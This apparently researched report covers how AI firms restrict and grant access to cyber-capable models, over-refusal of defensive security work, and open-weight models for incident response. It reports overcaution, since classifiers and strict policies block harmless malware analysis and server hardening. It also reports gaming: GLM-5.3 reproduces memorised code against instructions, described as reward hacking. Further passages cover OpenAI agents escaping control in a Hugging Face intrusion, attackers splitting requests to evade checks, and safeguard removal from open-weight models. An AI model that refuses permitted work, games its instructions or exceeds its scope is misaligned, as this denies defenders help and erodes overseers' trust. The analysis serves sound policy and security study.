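Suppose the wholesaler's investigator asks a model to explain what the captured script did, then to suggest safer settings for the server that runs the warehouse software. The ratings below are illustrative, and another expert might give different ones.

| Property | Explain the script | Suggest safer settings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Minimal, since the script already exists | None or almost none |
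| Offensive risk | Medium, since the script steals passwords | Negligible |
| Technical complexity | Three to ten years' experience | One to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite common | Quite common |

Linder and colleagues give three example policies. The strictest uses only two of the properties, and allows a request if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. A provider using it would suggest the server settings but refuse to explain the script, although the explanation would give an attacker very little. The researchers say this policy is certain to be too restrictive. The other two policies use all five properties. Both allow a request rated the same as the script explanation except that it would contribute more to an attack, so they would presumably allow the explanation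 too.

The strictest policy can block work on server settings too. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a model to review the settings for a company's internet domain and suggest safer ones. The experts rated the contribution to an attack as none or almost none and the defensive benefit as significant, but they rated the risk as medium, so the policy blocks the request.

Small changes to the investigator's requests would change the ratings. Fixing a broken copy of the script contributes more to an attack than explaining the script. An agent that changes the server's settings itself can do more harm than one that only suggests changes.

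### What the ratings leave undecided

The provider chooses how much risk to accept for a given benefit, and Linder and colleagues recommend no policy. Since customers suffer most of the harm from a mistaken refusal, a provider might still choose a policy that is too strict. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* presents the framework as a way to make such choices open to audit. If the provider published its policy, outsiders could at least see which trade-off it had made.

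The researchers used human experts to produce the ratings, but a provider handling millions of requests would need software that could imitate them. Even the experts disagreed on how much experience some tasks require. The researchers consider frequency especially subjective, and recommend measuring it from real use instead.

Two of the paper's examples suggest how uncertain the ratings are. In one, the user sets up an intrusion detection system and exempts a range of network addresses from its alerts. The experts rated this request's contribution to an attack as none or almost none and its risk as low. In the other, the user exempts a range of addresses from a monitoring system's alerts so that data can move outside business hours. The experts rated both the contribution and the risk of this request higher. Either exemption could allow for a company's nightly backups or help an intruder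 hide a theft.

An attacker can also split an attack into requests that each contribute little to it, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did. Linder and colleagues therefore call their method necessary but insufficient, and say providers also need to watch for patterns across requests.

A request gets the same ratings whoever sends it, so the provider cannot use the ratings to tell whether an authorised tester or an intruder wants an exploit. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users a more permissive policy, and sometimes giving other users a partial answer instead of a refusal.

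### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, while a limited number of organisations could seek access to more permissive models. The terms in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) still barred members from using the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems destructively or without permission.

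In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, without giving exact figures. OpenAI also added higher tiers that required more evidence that users were defenders. Users in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. The model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps investigators because malware seldom comes with its source code.

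The next version made the differences between tiers clearer. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published in May, shows how the company handles the same request at different levels. Its system flagged or refused an ordinary user's request for a program demonstrating a publicly known flaw, but gave the program to a verified user. The verified user's model then refused to try the program on a live system, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool to do so and checked it by breaking into a local test service. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show the intended policy, not how reliably the models follow it.

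For most verified defenders, OpenAI recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer classifier blocks on work such as malware analysis. OpenAI still blocked credential theft, hiding from security tools, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. It gave GPT-5.5-Cyber first to defenders of critical infrastructure, under closer checks.

In August, OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It kept using Trusted Access for Cyber to decide who gets in, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Blue members use general models without the system-level cyber filters, and Red members also use models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Members must verify their identity, make legal declarations about their work and accept monitoring.

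OpenAI announced a more capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November and rated its cyber abilities as Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that selected Daybreak Red customers got the model first and the rest would get it later. In OpenAI's tests, it turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166. Admitting the wrong customer could therefore do much more damage than a few months earlier.

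### Project Glasswing and the two versions of Claude

Anthropic began by giving its strongest model to far fewer users. In April it offered Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that maintain critical software. The group had about 40 members according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), or about 50 according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In June Anthropic expanded it to roughly 200, adding companies in power, water, health care and communications. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly got access too.

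Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both were the same underlying model, but Anthropic had lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos. Fable passed riskier requests to weaker models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The filters did not have to be precise, because trusted defenders could use Mythos for those requests.

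Anthropic still divides users this way between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but far more people can now apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program. The programme started in April with Claude Opus 4.7, which came with new classifiers for security requests. AppSec Santa (2026) discovered the programme after these classifiers blocked questions about a worm that attacked Claude Code. At first, the programme reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October it has had three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models. The table gives the current terms from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

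| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

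An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can therefore apply for a kind of model that only a few dozen organisations had in April. Some safeguards would remain, since the researcher's tier determines which ones Anthropic relaxes. The terms do not include the number of users admitted so far.

Organisations applying for Defense Access provide their legal name, address and registration number and describe their security work. Red Team Access requires background checks on staff and stronger evidence, such as security certifications or a record of published research. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, and existing Glasswing members move into that tier. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, election interference and any request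 with a stated malicious purpose.

Some defenders may need the programme for work that Anthropic considers harmless. Anthropic lists reverse engineering malware as benign in its categories for Fable's classifiers. But an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers on the generally available models might interrupt malware analysis, and advised professionals to apply if this happened.

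### What proof of identity cannot show

If few attackers pass verification, a suspicious request from a verified customer is less likely to come from an attacker. This helps most with attack logs, where attackers and defenders send nearly the same text. But checking a passport or a company's registration does not establish why the customer wants an exploit or whether the owner of a system has agreed to a test. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that somebody with authority approves each test in advance, but the provider still largely has to trust that confirmation.

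In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's approach to banks' identity checks on customers. A bank learns what a customer normally does so that it can notice anything unusual. Helton questions whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits. Either way, the method has a weakness in incident response, because a company that suddenly submits thousands of an intruder's commands is behaving unusually for a good reason.

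Even an honest customer can lose control of an agent, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its users did not intend. It advises Daybreak customers to isolate their agents, specify which systems the agents may access and have another model review risky actions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

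Providers therefore continue to monitor customers after verifying them, which usually requires storing their data. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the programme's application form in April, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from storing their requests. By mid-year, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* advised these customers to create a separate workspace with storage turned on. Under the current terms, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it, but all others must accept storage, even of evidence that contains working passwords. Anthropic plans to let some organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, where Anthropic's software would monitor it.

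A verified account also becomes a more attractive target for thieves. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September report ran models on access keys stolen from other customers, and a key with fewer restrictions would have been even more useful. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that confirm a login. Until 15 December, Anthropic lets Defense Access customers use API keys, the codes that connect their software to a model, if they replace them at least every seven days. Seven days is still plenty of time for a thief. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters needed only about 34 hours to steal login tokens from more than 40 companies.

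From 15 December, Defense Access customers will have to stop using long-lived API keys and adopt a phishing-proof login method. These measures protect better against a stolen code or password than against an intruder who already controls an employee's computer, and companies often seek access because they have just found an intruder in their systems.

### Approval in the middle of an intrusion

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber only after Hugging Face had begun analysing the log with its own model. Anthropic's current target of answering applications within two days might not have helped much. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July, when it cut off the intruding agents, it could have expected an answer on Wednesday, but it says its own agents completed their analysis in hours.

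A faster intrusion leaves even less time for verification. The attack that Sysdig recorded on 10 May took 69 minutes. Verification could still help the victim investigate afterwards, but it could not have helped save the database unless the victim had completed it before the attack.

Approval does not always give immediate access, either. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans and its service for software developers, an administrator must first assign the new access to particular staff or workspaces. Customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days for Mythos. If Anthropic rejects an application, the organisation can reapply after seven days.

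A small company such as the wholesaler would probably hire a security firm during an intrusion, but the firm's own access does not automatically cover work for clients. The firm needs separate approval for each service it sells, which Anthropic aims to give in about a week. Its staff must also operate the model themselves and review the results before the client sees them. A company could avoid most of the delay by asking its security firm beforehand whether it has this approval.

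### Who may be left out

In mid-2026, a developer of security software complained in *Cyber blocks*, a discussion on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, that Claude Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable. Anthropic's form sent the developer to Cursor to request verification, but Cursor did not yet offer it and planned to start with enterprise customers. Anthropic now accepts applications through outside tools that support its programme, which partly fixes this problem.

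Small firms still face higher barriers if they test other people's systems. To qualify for Red Team Access, a firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers, business registration at least a year old and recent evidence of its work. These requirements make it harder to pose as a testing firm, but they also exclude skilled testers who work alone.

Foreign organisations face other uncertainties. The earlier October version of Anthropic's terms said the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, although some of these investigate intrusions. The terms name no excluded countries. After the export controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos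 5 to some US organisations with the US government's approval. It says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible for Specialized Access, in the United States and abroad.

OpenAI argues that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to use objective criteria and automate more of the checks. This would make decisions quicker and more consistent, but OpenAI would still choose the criteria. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. The subsidy removes a financial barrier, but members still have to pass the checks.

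Both companies also let security firms build the models into the firms' own products, so defenders can benefit without direct access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) presents this as a way to reach more organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer it. A product that returns only a repair or an alert gives the user much less control.

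This approach avoids much of the problem of identifying attackers, but it is less flexible. The wholesaler could buy a product that finds and repairs flaws in its software, but an investigator could give the product the captured script and ask where the passwords went only if the maker had planned for that. Defenders who need to ask unexpected questions still need direct access to a model, or a model of their own.

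### Whether verified users get more help

The best evidence that special access reduces refusals comes from OpenAI's test of advanced, mostly offensive requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through the higher access tier, Daybreak Red, completed nearly all of them, while the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, made almost no difference. The higher tier had previously helped less, and researchers complained that the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests.

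Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but its only figures for verified users come from the same OpenAI test. Anthropic warns approved customers that its models and classifiers may still block work that their tier allows. Security specialists told InternetUA that they got erratic answers even after verification, which is consistent with this warning.

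Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, a customer quoted by OpenAI, says that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. He credits better reasoning as well as fewer refusals, so his experience does not show how much the wider access alone helped. A more permissive model is not always more useful. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws, possibly because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports.

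Anthropic can measure the effect of its filters by comparing Fable with Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2 on a set of scientific research tasks. For its cybersecurity tests, the company published only the Mythos scores.

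## Open-weight models run by the defender

A defender can avoid both the provider's filters and the wait for approval by running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did in July. In a guide published four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Boudier urges every enterprise security team to prepare for this immediately. The defender then has to do work that a provider would otherwise do, and the model is somewhat weaker than the best closed models, whose parameters are private.

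### What the defender gains

No provider reads or blocks the requests. The model itself may still refuse some, but recent open-weight models seldom refuse security work. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, so it would presumably accept an attack log too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused tasks, mostly in reverse engineering. A defender who expects to analyse malware should therefore check for refusals in advance.

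The evidence also stays inside the company, which matters most when it contains working credentials or when a contract forbids a model provider from storing it.

Once a defender has a copy of a model on its own server, the provider cannot change its filters or withdraw it the way Anthropic withdrew the hosted model Fable 5 in June. The model should therefore behave during an intrusion much as it did when the team tested it. It also keeps working if the company cuts its internet connection to stop an intruder from copying data.

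### Hardware and cost

The strongest open-weight models are far too large for an ordinary computer. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters. Researchers at imec, a Belgian chip research centre, ran it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips for *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026). They later ran a larger Chinese model, Kimi K3, on eight B300 chips, which have more memory and cost about 20 per cent more.

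| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the server | 1.5 terabytes | 2.3 terabytes |
| Sessions it could run at once | 24 | 16 |
| Total speed with 16 users | 170 tokens a second | 122 tokens a second |
| Median time per task | 26 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Tasks solved | 62.5% | 86.4% |

The tasks were programming jobs, and Kimi K3 may have seen some in training. GLM-5.2 solved as many as Claude Opus 4.8 but was much slower. Kimi K3 took about eight times as long as Claude Code, which implies that GLM-5.2 took more than five times as long.

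As a rough estimate based on these speeds, GLM-5.2 would need nearly three hours to write 100 tokens about each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's case, plus time to read the records. Hugging Face expected the work to take days by hand.

imec found that owning a server costs about as much as renting one for each hour of actual use. A server kept only for emergencies is therefore very expensive, because it is idle nearly all the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a suitable server rents for $50 an hour. Three days would cost $3,600, but a full year would cost $438,000. A small company could rent one when it needs it, provided it has arranged this beforehand, but the evidence would then sit on the rental company's hardware. A larger company could use its own server for triage or programming in ordinary weeks, which would also keep its staff in practice.

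Cheaper ways to use an open-weight model give up some of its benefits. In imec's test, a smaller model that fits on a single chip solved only about a third of the tasks, though it might still handle a short script from a phishing email. A defender can also pay the developer to run the full model. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both solved every time. But using GLM-5.2 this way would send the evidence to a company in China, which most investigators would like even less than sending it to Anthropic.

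### Preparing before an intrusion

A defender who runs an open-weight model also has to maintain the server. AI Security Ops' *Open Weight Models and Open Source Harnesses*, a podcast episode for security staff, lists patching, networking and monitoring among the added duties. According to the episode, the operator is also responsible for safety controls, such as isolating the agent and limiting its permissions, because there are no provider guardrails.

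Keeping the server separate from the company's network also protects the model from the intruder. JADEPUFFER's July ransomware targets AI model files, so a company that keeps its only copy on the affected network could lose the model just when it needs it.

The team also has to choose which copy to download. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Since the official versions refuse so little, a defender has little reason to trust a stranger's altered copy.

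The team can test the model on the log from an old intrusion whose details they already know. They can count how many stolen credentials it finds and how many it invents, and measure how long it takes. They can also add misleading text to the log and check whether the model treats it as true. They would learn more about its value in an investigation from this test than from any published score, since most of those measure programming or attack skills.

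The furniture wholesaler probably could not do any of this, but its security firm could, and a server shared among many clients would spend less time idle.

### How far open-weight models lag

AISI measures the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight model. It used 70 short tasks that test particular skills, and simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. The network results in the table come from one of these simulations, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps.

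| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the network suggests a longer lag, because it did worse than a model that was seven months older and not among the best even when it was released. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

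The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a later joint evaluation by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits.

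Later estimates of the lag behind closed models differ for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) announced in August. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites a September finding by an American developer, evidently Anthropic, that the model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Stokel-Walker reports the developer's finding that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. Irregular's tests of complete attacks suggest a longer lag, because the company saw similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out about eight months before GLM-5.3.

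A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve as quickly as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI also warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump closed models had made in April.

All of these tests measure attack skills. Some of those skills, such as reverse engineering, are also useful in defence, and Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model strong at it. A long investigation also requires a model to keep to a plan over many steps. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or had trouble working through such a long task. The second problem would worry an investigator more, because an agent that stalls partway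 through a log may miss credentials that appear later in it.

### GLM-5.3's broken instructions

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's October tests of the model, which raise a different concern. The model refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once each, the best result Irregular has seen so far from an open-weight model. The researchers then examined how it reached its answers in other tests and whether it obeyed the rules.

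In one set of tests, the researchers inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. A model that remembers the original program can find the flaw by noticing what has changed. Remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined. This broke no rule, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too. But a defender's captured malware may be new, and nobody outside the wholesaler has seen its in-house software, so the model may do worse on such material than it did in the tests.

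In separate tests, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by evading the conditions meant to make that result meaningful.

An investigator could be misled in the same way. If the script sent to Maria resembles a well-known one, the model might report the address where the well-known version sends stolen passwords, even though the intruder has changed it. The wholesaler would then block the wrong address. The model might not follow an instruction to rely only on the file, so the investigator has to check the address in the script itself.

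It is harder to say whether GLM-5.3 would also break a rule such as "do not run this program". A model may be unable to identify code it has recalled from memory, but it can easily detect whether it has run a program. Pogorelec doesn't report how often the violations occurred or compare GLM-5.3 with closed models under the same rule. There is reason to suspect closed models of breaking rules too, given what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

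Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably such a model follows restrictions before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions. This is more important for a local model because no provider is monitoring it, but the defender can record everything the model writes. Restricted permissions are still a safer way to enforce the most important rules.

### Attackers can use the same models

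Intruders can get all the same benefits from a local model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals gain most from running agents privately, where no provider can watch them. He expects them to use such agents at many stages of an attack. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses control of a model when it releases the weights, because others can remove the safeguards and share copies.

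There is good evidence that the safeguards are weak. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development in the joint British and American tests. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its restrictions had been removed, and the House report puts the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai did delay the release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without those systems.

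Attackers have apparently begun to use open-weight models. The House report cites public accounts of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker used a Chinese testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Limiting the attacker to hosted models might not have prevented the break-ins, since criminals and spies had already carried out large campaigns with Claude. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that open-weight models now give "frontier capability" to anyone. The tests suggest that these models are still several months behind the frontier, though an attacker doesn't need the best model to break into a poorly defended company.

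Hugging Face has been inconsistent about altered models. Its rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access, and in October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive use. Stokel-Walker found others still available, and the company did not explain why it treated them differently. Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but downloading an altered version is easier.

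### The case against Chinese models

The Republican chairmen of two US House committees published their report on 20 November. It argues that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models much as telephone companies once came to depend on cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. The chairmen recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the administration was considering a broader measure, a ban on open-source models.

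The evidence for widespread use is solid. The committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. But *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A model built into a product that millions of people use is hard to replace, whereas an investigator who uses one for three days can switch to another for the next case if one is available.

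Dependence on a model's developer could still affect defenders over time. The report says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that lost access to new models could keep the copy it has, but would fall behind attackers who obtained a newer one.

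Hidden faults are the more serious worry for an investigator. The report warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that they could build security weaknesses into foreign systems. A model might, for example, have been trained to overlook traces of Chinese state hackers. The House report includes an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force, so the concern is plausible. AISI and Irregular reported no such sabotage in the tests described here, but they were not looking for it. The report's classified annex may also contain evidence that outsiders cannot check.

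Running the model offline prevents it from sending anything to China, but it can still give wrong answers. A team can test the model on an old intrusion by a Chinese group, or give the same log to a model from another country and compare the findings. Neither method would catch every hidden fault, but both could reveal some before an intrusion.

### Whether defenders would be left without help

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open source is the fastest way to put them "in everyone’s hands". Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai makes a similar argument for smaller security teams and developers of open-source software. Both companies benefit when people download open models. Nvidia also benefits because it sells the chips that run them, and Stokel-Walker also reports its purchase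 of Hugging Face. Andrew Ng, another supporter, calls the July intrusion a clear example of how open models make defence easier.

The July case shows that a local model can complete an investigation that hosted models have blocked, but not how many other defenders are in that position. Their number has probably fallen since, because Anthropic's filters now block less and both Anthropic and OpenAI admit many more verified defenders. If Chinese models disappeared, defenders with approved access would still have help, but those that have not applied or cannot send their evidence off-site might not.

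Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, favours giving strong cyber abilities to trusted defenders first. He writes in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI began doing this earlier in the year to give defenders an advantage. AISI likewise describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A longer lag therefore helps a company with access to the best closed models, but leaves a company that depends on a local model with a weaker one.

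A ban on using Chinese models would do little to lengthen that time, because criminals would ignore it and existing copies would remain in circulation. It might still reduce American companies' dependence on China, which is the chairmen's main aim, but in security work the burden would fall on defenders who obey the law.

The chairmen partly accept this problem. Their report finds that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance companies want, and its first recommendation is to build one. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says companies should not have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If the ban on Chinese models in sensitive infrastructure took effect before such an American model existed, a power company with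 an intruder in its network and no approved access to a hosted model would have to use a weaker local model or read the log by hand.
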